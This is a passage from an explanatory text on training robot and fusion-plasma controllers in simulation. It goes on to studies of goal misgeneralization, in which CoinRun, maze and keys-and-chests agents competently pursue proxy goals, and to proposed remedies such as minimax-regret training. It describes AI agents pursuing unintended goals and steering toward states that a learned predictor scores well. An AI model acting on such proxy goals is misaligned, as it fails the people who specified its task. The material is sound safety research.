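Hwangbo and colleagues tested their robot on flat ground. On rough ground, a robot must respond to terrain features it cannot sense directly, such as a step in front of its foot or a slippery surface. Lee and colleagues found that a network given only onboard sensor readings failed to learn to walk on rough ground in a reasonable time when trained directly by reinforcement learning. They therefore trained two networks, a *teacher* and a *student*.

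The teacher learns by reinforcement learning in the simulator. It receives the readings that the real robot's sensors could supply, plus 71 numbers available only in the simulator. These include the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the slope, forces and friction under the foot, whether the thighs and shanks are touching anything, and any outside force on the body. The first part of the teacher network compresses this privileged information into 64 numbers, and the second part combines them with the sensor readings to choose an action. Training takes about twelve hours on a desktop computer.

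The student receives no privileged information. Its input is the command and the last two seconds of readings from the robot's own sensors, which include its joint angles and an estimate of its body's speed. It controls the simulated robot, and at every step the program also computes what the teacher would have done in the same situation. The student then adjusts itself to make this quantity small:

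$$\mathcal{L} = (\bar{a} - a)^2 + (\bar{l} - l)^2$$

Here $a$ is the student's action and $l$ its own set of 64 numbers, while $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{l}$ are the teacher's. The second term trains the student to infer from its recent movements the information that the simulator gave the teacher directly. The student does the walking during this stage because it will make mistakes that the teacher would not, and it needs to learn how the teacher would recover from them. This stage takes about four hours. The engineers then discard the teacher and copy the student to the robot without further training.

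The method descends from one called "learning by cheating". According to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), it got the name *privileged learning* when Lee and colleagues applied it to four-legged robots.

The reward code never scores the student, which gets its goal entirely by copying the teacher. If the teacher had learned to pursue a proxy, the student would learn to pursue it too, unless the proxy left no trace in the student's sensor readings.

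To test what the student had learned about its surroundings, Lee and colleagues froze it and trained another network, a decoder, to reconstruct the privileged information from the student's activations. When the robot stepped onto a wet whiteboard, the decoder's estimate of friction fell as soon as the first foot slipped, and rose again about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground. When they added 10 kg to the robot, the decoder estimated a downward force on the body.

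The student also developed a reflex for steps that the researchers had not programmed. On flat ground, its left front foot rises at most 12.9 cm. If the foot hits the edge of a step, the student lifts it by up to 22.5 cm on the next swing. The teacher receives the height of the ground as input, so it can lift its feet in time, but the student has to hit the step first.

Kumar and colleagues used a variant of this method. Their policy receives eight numbers that summarize 17 properties of the simulated world, including the load on the robot, the strength of its motors, the friction and the height of the ground. After training the policy by reinforcement learning, they trained a second network to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movement. On the real robot, the second network supplies these numbers to the unchanged policy.

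They tested this in simulation over conditions slightly broader than those of training. The policy succeeded in 76.2 per cent of attempts with the true summary, 73.5 per cent with the estimated one, and 52.1 per cent without the second network. A version that estimated the 17 physical properties instead of the summary succeeded in 56.5 per cent. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the robot does not need accurate values for friction or load. Two different physical causes may require the same change in gait, and the summary has to distinguish them only when they require different changes.

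### Results on real ground

Lee and colleagues trained the robot's policy in simulation, only on rigid hills, steps and stairs. They then tested the robot in a forest, in mud, snow and running water, and on mountain trails. It averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 in mud, while an earlier hand-designed controller averaged about 0.2 on both. In thick vegetation it averaged 0.25, and the earlier controller failed completely. The policy also drove two robots in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which robots search underground spaces and operators may not touch them. It completed four 60-minute missions without a failure.

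In an indoor test, the robot carried a 10 kg load, nearly a quarter of its weight. The simulated robot had never carried a load, but the real one still climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm and kept within 10 degrees of the commanded direction on flat ground. The earlier controller could not climb any step with the load.

Kumar and colleagues' A1 never failed in trials on sand, mud and tall grass. It succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts to walk down a flight of stairs on a hiking trail, 80 per cent of attempts to cross a pile of cement or pebbles, and 90 per cent of attempts to cross an oily sheet with plastic over its feet. Indoors, they ran only five trials per condition, so those percentages are rough. The robot failed when it dropped suddenly on the stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once. With a heavy load and without the second network, it usually stayed upright but did not move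 forward.

These are capability failures. No robot in these experiments trotted competently in the wrong direction. But the researchers were testing whether the robot could walk and did not look for mistaken goals.

### Humanoids

Two-legged robots came later, and Aljalbout and colleagues count them among the more recent successes of simulators that run thousands of robots at once. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) also uses a teacher and a student. The teacher receives the last five sets of readings and the corresponding privileged information. The student receives the last hundred sets of readings and has to reproduce both the teacher's actions and the privileged information. The program adds a mirror image of each piece of training data, with left and right exchanged, so that the robot learns to move equally well on both sides.

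A third stage then trains the student further by reinforcement learning, with only the critic receiving privileged information. This stage helps because the teacher's behaviour may not suit a student with less information. A teacher that receives the exact height of the next step can clear it by a centimetre. The student should lift its foot higher in case its estimate is wrong, but it cannot learn to do so from a teacher that has no need to. In the third stage, the reward penalizes the student for its own stumbles and falls, so it can learn to leave more room.

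### Why the goal carried over

The walking policies succeeded outside the simulator partly because they received their goal as an input and did not have to identify it. ANYmal's command varied at random during training, like the target orientation of OpenAI's block, so training favoured policies that followed the command.

A command to move forward at half a metre per second also means the same in the simulator and outside it, because the robot's own body determines which way is forward. This is an advantage over the coordinates in the warehouse example, which depend on where somebody places the origin of the map. The A1 receives no command, so its goal of moving forward is fixed in the network, but it needs no map either.

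The robot's speed estimate is a possible weak point. Hwangbo and colleagues rewarded their policy according to the robot's true speed, but the robot estimates its speed from its joints and inertial sensors. If the estimate were consistently 0.2 metres per second too low, the robot would walk steadily at 0.7 metres per second when the operator asked for 0.5, and nothing in its sensor readings would reveal the error. During training, they added random noise of up to 0.08 metres per second to the policy's speed input. As with the reported orientation of OpenAI's block, this noise does not help the policy notice a constant error.

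A policy that reliably follows commands will also follow harmful ones. ANYmal's policy for rough ground uses no camera input, and Lee and colleagues write that "if the machine is commanded to walk off a cliff, it will." The goal would then have transferred from simulation as the designers intended, and the operator would have to notice the cliff.

### A simpler simulator for navigation

Hwangbo and colleagues needed an accurate model of the motors before their robot could walk, but a less detailed simulation worked better for navigating a building. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to guide a four-legged robot to a point up to 30 metres away, using a depth camera and an estimate of how far the robot had moved. Once a second, the policy chooses a speed and a turning rate, and a separate controller moves the legs to match.

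They trained this policy in two kinds of simulation. The detailed one simulated the legs, the joint forces and the contact with the ground 240 times a second. The simple one left out the legs and moved the robot directly to where the chosen speed would have taken it, unless something was in the way. They then ran each policy 15 times on Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot, in an office lobby that none of the policies had trained in.

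| Training simulation | Success in a simulated copy of the lobby | Success in the real lobby |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, in the Habitat simulator | 60 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Detailed, in the iGibson simulator | 20 per cent | about 67 per cent |
| Simple, in Habitat | 93 per cent | 100 per cent |

The detailed simulations predicted real performance poorly, and for iGibson the error was in the robot's favour. The policies' success also depended on the simulator. For the A1 robot, a policy trained with Habitat's detailed physics succeeded in 49.8 per cent of attempts there but only 22.3 per cent with iGibson's, although both simulators use the same physics engine.

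Truong and colleagues give two reasons why the simple simulation worked better. First, it was faster, producing 500 million steps of practice in three days, while the detailed one produced 50 million in seven. Second, policies trained in the detailed simulation learned to rely on details of the simulated legs. The simulated leg controller could be unstable at high speeds, and these policies chose low speeds even on the real robot, where they often got stuck near obstacles. Spot's own controller does not have this instability, and policies trained without simulated legs never learned to compensate for it.

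The experiment does not show how much each reason contributed, because the policies trained in the simple simulation also had ten times as much practice. The difference between the two simulators is better evidence for the second reason.

Jakobi had used the same principle in the 1990s, when he made whatever had no basis in reality too unreliable for a controller to use. Truong and colleagues instead left much of it out of their simulator. A simulator with fewer features gives the policy fewer opportunities to depend on something that does not exist in reality. They could do this only because Spot came with a good controller for its legs, and they say that walking, like handling objects with fingers, still requires detailed simulation. They kept walls, furniture and distances, because the policy needs these to get to the right place.

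They then added back one detail to the simple simulation. They sent the real Spot 6,000 random commands in an empty room, recorded how far its actual speeds differed from the commanded ones, and gave the simulated robot similar errors. The policy still succeeded every time and took more direct paths.

The researchers judged real-world success by Spot's own estimate of how far it had moved, and the policy also steers by an estimate of the robot's movement. If both use the same estimate, an error in it would lead the robot to the wrong place and still count as a success. The error is probably small over the average distance of 10 metres, but the experiment does not show whether the policy goes to the target or to where the estimate places the target.

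### The magnetic controller for the TCV tokamak

Direct measurement is even harder in a fusion reactor. Physicists study nuclear fusion as a source of energy in tokamaks, ring-shaped vessels that use magnetic fields to hold a plasma away from the walls. A plasma is a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The TCV tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland, has a vessel 1.5 metres high and 19 coils that control the plasma's position and shape. Physicists often want a tall, narrow plasma, which drifts up or down and hits the wall within a fraction of a second unless the coils keep correcting it.

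Engineers usually build separate controllers for the plasma's position, shape and electric current. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, replaced these controllers with one network. Ten thousand times a second, the network receives 92 measurements, mostly from magnetic sensors around the vessel, along with the targets for that moment, and sets the voltage of all 19 coils.

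None of these sensors measures the plasma's boundary, which must be inferred from the magnetic field. The simulator calculates the boundary at every step by solving equations that balance the plasma's pressure against the magnetic forces. The reward code could therefore measure the distance between the boundary and a series of target points, and compare the plasma's current with its target. It converted each error into a score between 0 and 1 and combined the scores, usually giving extra weight to the worst one. This stopped the policy from making up for a badly wrong shape with an excellent current.

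The researchers knew some quantities only roughly, such as the plasma's electrical resistance, so they varied these between simulated attempts, as OpenAI did with the block. Variation does not help where the simulator lacks the relevant physics. Its equations describe a smooth, symmetrical plasma and cannot reproduce some instabilities that suddenly end real experiments. Without further precautions, a policy might have earned an excellent score in simulation by keeping the plasma on the edge of such an instability.

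The researchers therefore used the reward and the rules for ending an attempt to keep the policy away from these states, a technique they call *learned-region avoidance*. If the plasma's current fell too low, a coil's current rose too high, or the magnetic field at the plasma's edge came near a known stability limit, the program stopped the attempt and gave the policy a large penalty. The policy learned to stay in states where the simulator was reasonably accurate, so the simulator's errors in other states did not matter much.

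This approach has two drawbacks. The policy may avoid states that would be harmless or even useful on the real machine, and the researchers can only exclude errors they already know about. The approach also deliberately adds to the goal. The physicists want a plasma of a certain shape, and the policy pursues that shape while avoiding states where its training would be misleading. On a real tokamak this addition is mostly welcome, because many of the states that the simulator gets wrong are also dangerous to the machine.

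In the experiments, a conventional controller created the plasma and then handed control to the network, which had not been adjusted to the real machine. The researchers afterwards used a separate program to reconstruct the plasma's boundary from the magnetic measurements. In the first demonstration, the typical error was less than 1 per cent for the current and less than 1 cm for the boundary, in a vessel about 50 cm wide. The reconstruction relies on the magnetic sensors and on equations similar to the simulator's, so it might miss an error that the two programs share. Photographs from inside the vessel provide a rougher check that does not depend on the sensors.

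The same method produced several other plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, which the network held for a fifth of a second. The researchers only had to change the targets and the reward and train a new policy.

*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) deals with weaknesses of these first policies, which took long to train, did not shape the plasma accurately enough, and tended to let its current settle slightly away from the target. The DeepMind team gave the policy a running total of the error in the current, so that a small but persistent error would add up to a noticeable one. With this and changes to the reward and the training, shape accuracy improved by up to 65 per cent in simulation, and training for a new task took at most a third of the time. Tests on the TCV supported the simulation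 results.

### Who supplies the target

The plasma controller's goal carried over to the real reactor for the same reasons as the robot's. A physicist gives the policy its targets, and a plasma boundary 10 cm from the wall is the same thing in the simulator and in the vessel. Even the coordinates carry over, because the simulator models one particular vessel, the TCV, whose engineers know exactly where every coil is.

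These advantages come from how narrow the tasks are. A person decides where ANYmal should walk and what shape the plasma should have, and the researchers wrote rewards that describe the intended result in detail. Neither policy has to recognize its goal in an unfamiliar scene, unlike the warehouse robot, which has to recognize a loading bay. Success at following a target is therefore weak evidence about what an agent would pursue if it had to work out the target itself.

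Later work on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego had a target that was harder to specify, a high-pressure plasma without tearing. Tearing is an instability in which the magnetic field lines break and reconnect and the plasma loses heat. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo, Kim and colleagues trained a network on data from past experiments to predict the plasma's pressure and the risk of tearing, because no physical simulator was fast and accurate enough. The reward increased with the pressure while the predicted risk was below a threshold. Above the threshold, it decreased as the risk grew.

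On the real machine, the policy kept the predicted risk below the threshold under conditions in which tearing is likely. But training rewarded the policy for low predicted risk, which corresponds to a stable plasma only where the network is accurate. If the network wrongly predicted low risk for some high-pressure plasma, the policy would steer towards it as readily as towards one that was actually stable.

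## CoinRun and the maze, where competent agents pursued the wrong goal

Unlike ANYmal and the plasma controller, an agent that plays an arcade game usually receives no target. It sees only the screen, so it has to learn from reward what to aim for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained such agents, changed one feature of the games, and watched where the agents went.

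Every test in this section took place in simulation. The agents moved from one set of levels to another in the same sort of program, usually with the same physics and graphics. This let researchers change one thing at a time while the agents kept most of their skills. Many things change at once for a physical robot, so the results cannot show how often one would stay competent enough to pursue a wrong goal.

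### CoinRun

CoinRun comes from Procgen, a collection of games in which a program generates each level, so that an agent cannot do well by memorizing a few of them. The player starts at the left and must get past pits and monsters to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. In the test, they put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

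Measuring how thoroughly an agent ignores a coin is hard, because the coin often lies in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a program that only moved right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50 per cent. The researchers attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

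Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels. With a share of 2 per cent, agents went for the coin much more often in the test, and larger shares helped further. The researchers counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that reached the end without the coin, so that they would not mistake a lack of skill for pursuit of the wrong goal.

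### What the critic learned

The CoinRun agent trained with both a policy, which Langosco and colleagues call the *actor*, and a critic. They compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference.

To test the actor, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. An agent whose goal was the wall would have stopped there or come back to it. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, even though the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic and actor had trained together on the same coins, but neither had learned to value the coin; the critic had learned to value the wall, and the actor had learned to move right.

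Examining a robot's critic, which outputs a single number, may not reveal the robot's goal. In CoinRun, it would have given the wrong answer. Langosco and colleagues also point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic's estimates were correct. They compared the actor and critic only in CoinRun, so the two may differ less in other agents.

The wall test also qualifies the common summary, repeated in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), that the agent navigates to the coin's original location. In ordinary levels the agent does end up there, but only because it can go no further right.

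### The maze

In another Procgen game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they put it at a random spot in the test, the mouse still went to the corner.

They also placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, and increased the size of the region from 1 to 16. Larger regions made the agent better at finding cheese in fully random mazes. But it kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese.

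In another version, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a random place in each maze so that location was no longer a clue. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. This figure is based on 102 trials and leaves out those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. The reward code does not determine which object was right, since the designers never specified whether colour or shape mattered.

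In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. In new situations, shape usually guided the agents' choices more than colour did. The two experiments used different objects and training, so they do not refute each other. But they suggest that an engineer cannot assume in advance whether the warehouse robot will look for something yellow or something rectangular.

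### Keys and chests

In both games so far, the proxy matched the reward perfectly in the original training levels. The match is looser in Langosco and colleagues' last game, keys and chests. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys and earns reward for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

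In the test, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless, and this delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, where the game displays the ones the player already has. The simulator draws these pictures, but there are no objects there to collect.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys because it came across them more often than it earned reward. During training, picking up keys was a good guide to how well a game was going.

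### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues wanted a test that would separate a misdirected agent from a broken one. They compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ that a policy takes through its world. In one, the policy is an *agent* that steers towards some goal $R$. In the other, it is a *device* $d$, a fixed rule for reacting to inputs:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

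Here $\eta$ is the probability assigned to each goal or rule before looking at the path. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths there are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation.

The test used a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each square was a possible goal, and the devices were rules that react only to what is directly ahead. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

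| Path | Agent | Device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, policy reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99 per cent |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99 per cent |
| Start moved, policy wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 7 per cent |
| Goal moved, policy finds it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99 per cent |

The test classified all four correctly. But the researchers had constructed the paths to imitate each kind of behaviour, so the result checks the definition and not a trained network. They say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds and that it is hard to choose sensible starting probabilities for the goals.

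Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the problem without using probabilities. They count a model as capable of a task in some setting if a little further training or a better prompt would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, a model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

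Unlike Langosco and colleagues' definition, this one also covers systems that learned without reward. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, in which it had to ask for the missing values. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

The other difference is that Shah and colleagues require the model to be capable of the intended task. A CoinRun agent might run to the end of the level and miss a coin on a ledge that it could reach only with a jump it has never learned and could not learn quickly. This is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the agent is goal-directed and earns no reward, but it is a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition.

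### Goals that training cannot tell apart

In the original CoinRun training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" called for practically the same behaviour. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this *goal-environment ambiguity*. Their paper is about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, but the idea is general. An environment is ambiguous between an intended reward $U$ and another reward $\tilde{U}$ if, in every version $\sigma$ of the environment used for training, the same policies are best for both:

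$$\arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde{U}] \quad \text{for every training version } \sigma$$

They prove that if a training method may return any policy that is optimal in training, and the two goals diverge widely outside training, the method may return a policy that pursues the wrong goal there. As with the four warehouse robots, the reward in training does not distinguish between these policies.

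The theorem shows only that the wrong goal may result. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, explains why networks might favour simpler goals. A simpler goal should take fewer of the network's adjustable numbers to specify, so more settings of the network would produce it and training would be more likely to reach one. The post's two contributors propose experiments but had not run any when they posted it. A commenter suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

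Two goals can also be hard to tell apart even when training contains the information that distinguishes them. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, which destroy monsters but earn no points themselves. An agent trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. When it played for 200 steps, it had often destroyed all the monsters early on, but it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200. The first agent's training and test differed only in length, which engineers who train robots in short simulated attempts may not think to vary.

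An agent that keeps learning can sometimes correct itself. Shah and colleagues also trained an agent that earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. As it got better at chopping, it deforested most of its worlds and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when few remained. In a version where trees could not regrow once all of them were gone, the agent cut them all down. Most robots trained in simulation stop learning before they leave it, so they would not have the chance to recover that the first agent had.

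### How much the wrong goal costs in training

A single level with the coin in a different place can resolve the ambiguity under Friedl and colleagues' definition, because the best policy for getting the coin is no longer the best policy for reaching the end of the level. One level is not enough in practice, and a rough calculation shows why.

Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels has the coin in a random place. One agent always gets the coin and earns 10 points per level. The other runs to the end, and in the varied levels it hits the coin by accident 60 per cent of the time, which is about what Armstrong and colleagues measured. If neither agent ever dies, the second earns on average

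$$10\,(1-\alpha) + 10 \times 0.6\,\alpha \;=\; 10 - 4\alpha$$

| Share of varied levels | Average reward of the wrong goal | Reward lost | Levels with a missed coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | None | None |
| 0.1 per cent | 9.996 | 0.04 per cent | 1 in 2,500 |
| 1 per cent | 9.96 | 0.4 per cent | 1 in 250 |
| 2 per cent | 9.92 | 0.8 per cent | 1 in 125 |
| 10 per cent | 9.6 | 4 per cent | 1 in 25 |
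| All | 6 | 40 per cent | 2 in 5 |

When the coin is out of place in 2 per cent of training levels, pursuing the wrong goal loses an agent an average of 0.08 points per level. Learning to avoid falling into a pit in one more level out of every hundred would gain it 0.1 points per level, so jumping slightly better would raise its score more than learning the right goal. At 0.1 per cent, training rarely has a chance to correct the agent. Langosco and colleagues ran 256 games side by side, and at that rate none of them would have the coin out of place about three-quarters of the time. Even when such a level comes up, the agent usually gets the coin by accident, so it is still rewarded for running to the end.

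Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level *distinguishing* if pursuing the proxy in it can lose reward. They scale rewards so that no policy can lose more than 1 in a level, and they assume that training finds some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. If a fraction $\alpha$ of levels are distinguishing, a policy with the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training may stop at that policy. In the CoinRun example the loss is only $0.4\alpha$ on this scale, so training that stops within 1 per cent of the best could settle on the wrong goal even if up to 2.5 per cent of levels are varied.

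They tested this in three grid games with ordinary domain randomization, drawing levels at random from a fixed mixture. In two of them, one with cheese usually in a corner and one with keys and chests, agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun may therefore not be enough for other tasks.

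### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing which levels the agent practises on. They define a policy's *regret* in a level $\theta$ as the difference between the most reward any policy could earn there and what this policy earns:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

In *minimax-regret* training, a second program, the adversary, searches for the mixture of levels in which the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains to reduce that regret. An agent that runs past the coin has no regret in an ordinary level and a regret of 10 in a level where it misses the coin, so an ideal adversary would give it only levels where it misses the coin. When 0.1 per cent of levels were varied, the wrong goal lowered the average score by 0.004 points per level under ordinary training, but it would lower it by 10 under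 this adversary.

The adversary must compare the policy's score with the best achievable score, because if it picked the levels with the lowest scores, it might choose mazes in which the cheese is walled off, where every policy scores zero and there is nothing to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward under any mixture of the levels the adversary can use.

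In the experiments, one adversary stored high-regret levels and replayed them, and a more flexible one also made small changes to them. In the game where the cheese was usually in a corner, both adversaries produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. With exact regret scores, the flexible adversary succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

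Those exact scores came from a program that solved each maze, and nobody has such a program for a warehouse. The practical alternative is to compare the policy's score with the best score an agent has achieved in that level. In keys and chests, the flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. Agents rarely do well by chance in levels with few chests, so the best recorded score was too low and the adversary overlooked those levels.

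The method also depends on a simulator that can produce distinguishing levels and on reward code that is correct in them. The two adversaries could not help when the training mixture contained no such levels and their changes could not create any. When their changes could move the cheese away from the corner, the method worked even if the mixture started without such levels. As with automatic domain randomization, the warehouse engineers would still have to build a simulator that can place the steel platform outside the loading zone.

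### Learning several rewards

Armstrong and colleagues accept that the training levels cannot determine the goal, and look for rewards that fit those levels but differ in new ones. Their method, ACE (algorithm for concept extrapolation), first learns from the ordinary levels which situations earned reward. The agent then plays 50 levels with the coin placed at random, mostly moving right, and saves the images from the first 50 steps without receiving any reward. ACE compares these images with the rewarded ones and produces two candidate rewards. In CoinRun, one corresponded to reaching the end and the other to getting the coin.

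The method can then train a "prudent" agent on the average of the two rewards. Alternatively, the program can show a person one typical image for each candidate reward, and the agent trains on the one the person chooses for 100,000 steps in the new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that always moves right | 55.50 per cent |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13 per cent |
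| ACE, prudent | 65.42 per cent |
| ACE, after a person's choice | 71.70 per cent |

The agent with the chosen reward turned back for a coin it had passed, which the ordinary agent never did in the same situation. The improvement is real, but the paper overstates it by claiming to have solved the problem. Even the best agent failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of levels, though it probably died in some of those. Armstrong and colleagues say that the method uses no new reward information in the new environment. That is true of the prudent agent, but the best result required a person to pick the right reward.

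The algorithm is proprietary to Aligned AI, the company that published the paper, so outsiders cannot easily check the result or try it on other games. It also needs images from the new environment before the agent starts work there. A warehouse company could collect these by driving the robot round the real hall, and a person could easily choose between a picture of the loading bay and one of the fire exit. Getting the algorithm to propose the right candidates would be harder, because a real hall has many more than two possibilities.

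### Giving the policy its reward

Another approach is to give the policy its reward as an input. *Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins and colleagues, 2026) trained policies whose only inputs are their own recent rewards and actions. In a racing game, such a policy can keep steering the same way while the reward stays high and correct its course when the reward drops. Because it never receives an image, it cannot learn to depend on the track's appearance.

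When the researchers changed the game's colours, the policy's average score fell from 775 to 716, a small drop compared with the variation between runs. The same policy, without retraining, drove in a three-dimensional version of the game and steered a simulated robot along corridors in digital copies of two real buildings.

The policy needs to receive its reward wherever it is used, so somebody has to compute the reward there. In the corridors, the reward was computed from the robot's position relative to recorded waypoints. If the map were shifted, like the warehouse robot's, the policy would follow the wrong path while its reward stayed high. The reward also has to be informative at every step. CoinRun gives a reward only for the coin, so a policy of this type would receive only zeros until the level ended. Performance also suffers when one number has to represent a complicated situation.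 In three tasks, the policies reached 95, 66 and 70 per cent of the score of ordinary ones.

Byrd and colleagues did not test whether their method prevents goal misgeneralization, and an experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that including reward among an agent's inputs does not prevent it. In that experiment, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it initially did not know. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one, and its input included the rewards it had just received. During training, a partner sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the worst order, the agent followed that one too. It was penalized repeatedly and did far worse than a policy that moved at random.

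The sphere agent had the information it needed in its input the whole time. But its partners in training had always been right, so the policy had probably never had a reason to treat a penalty as a sign to stop following. Byrd and colleagues' policies used reward because they had no other information to rely on. The researchers who built the sphere agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners, including bad ones.

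### Goals or reflexes

The two definitions partly answer the objection that these agents have no goals and that "move right" is a reflex. Shah and colleagues require only that behaviour fits a goal, and say explicitly that the model need not represent the goal internally or desire it. Langosco and colleagues compare how well a goal and a reflex explain the behaviour.

The objection still has some force for CoinRun. The agent kept moving right even after passing through the wall, as it would if it had a fixed habit of holding the right arrow. The crude program that held the right arrow collected nearly as many coins as the agent. Langosco and colleagues calculated their measure only for the constructed paths on the grid, so it does not settle the question for the CoinRun agent.

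The maze agent's behavior is harder to explain as a reflex. Kruskal's algorithm, which generates these mazes, leaves exactly one route between any two squares. The route to the upper right corner differs in every maze and often starts by leading away from the corner. A simple rule such as "go up if you can, otherwise right" would get stuck in the first dead end. A policy that reaches the corner in unfamiliar mazes must somehow use the layout of the walls.

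Brown and Young give better evidence that such agents have stable preferences. They trained 108 agents in small mazes, 12 to find a single object, such as a red cross, and 96 to find one object and then a different one. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairings of 24 objects, many of them new to the agent, and recorded which it reached first. If an agent's choices are coherent, it should be possible to give each object a score $s$ such that

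$$P(\text{A before B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A scores 1 point more than B, and B 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and A over C 88 per cent of the time. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairings and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. They were right in 89.73 per cent of cases, although training had never rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between unfamiliar objects. A set of unrelated reflexes would probably not produce such consistent choices, but a network that heads for whatever most resembles its training object might, so the result does not show that the agents represent a goal internally.

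Researchers can answer that question directly only if they can read the policy. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. It solved a small grid level where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. Its rules showed that it had learned a way through that level, not the general task of reaching the goal. Most robot policies are neural networks with far too many parameters to read this way.

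The agents that Brown and Young trained on two objects in turn also kept some of the first goal. After 3 million steps of training on the second object, they still valued features of the first, even features that the second did not have. When the two objects shared a feature, such as a colour, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's new features. As a result, reversing the training order could change an agent's final preferences. Engineers often train a robot on one task in simulation and then adapt it to another, and a robot that does the second task well may still be drawn to objects from the first.

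## Robot arms that reach for the remembered place

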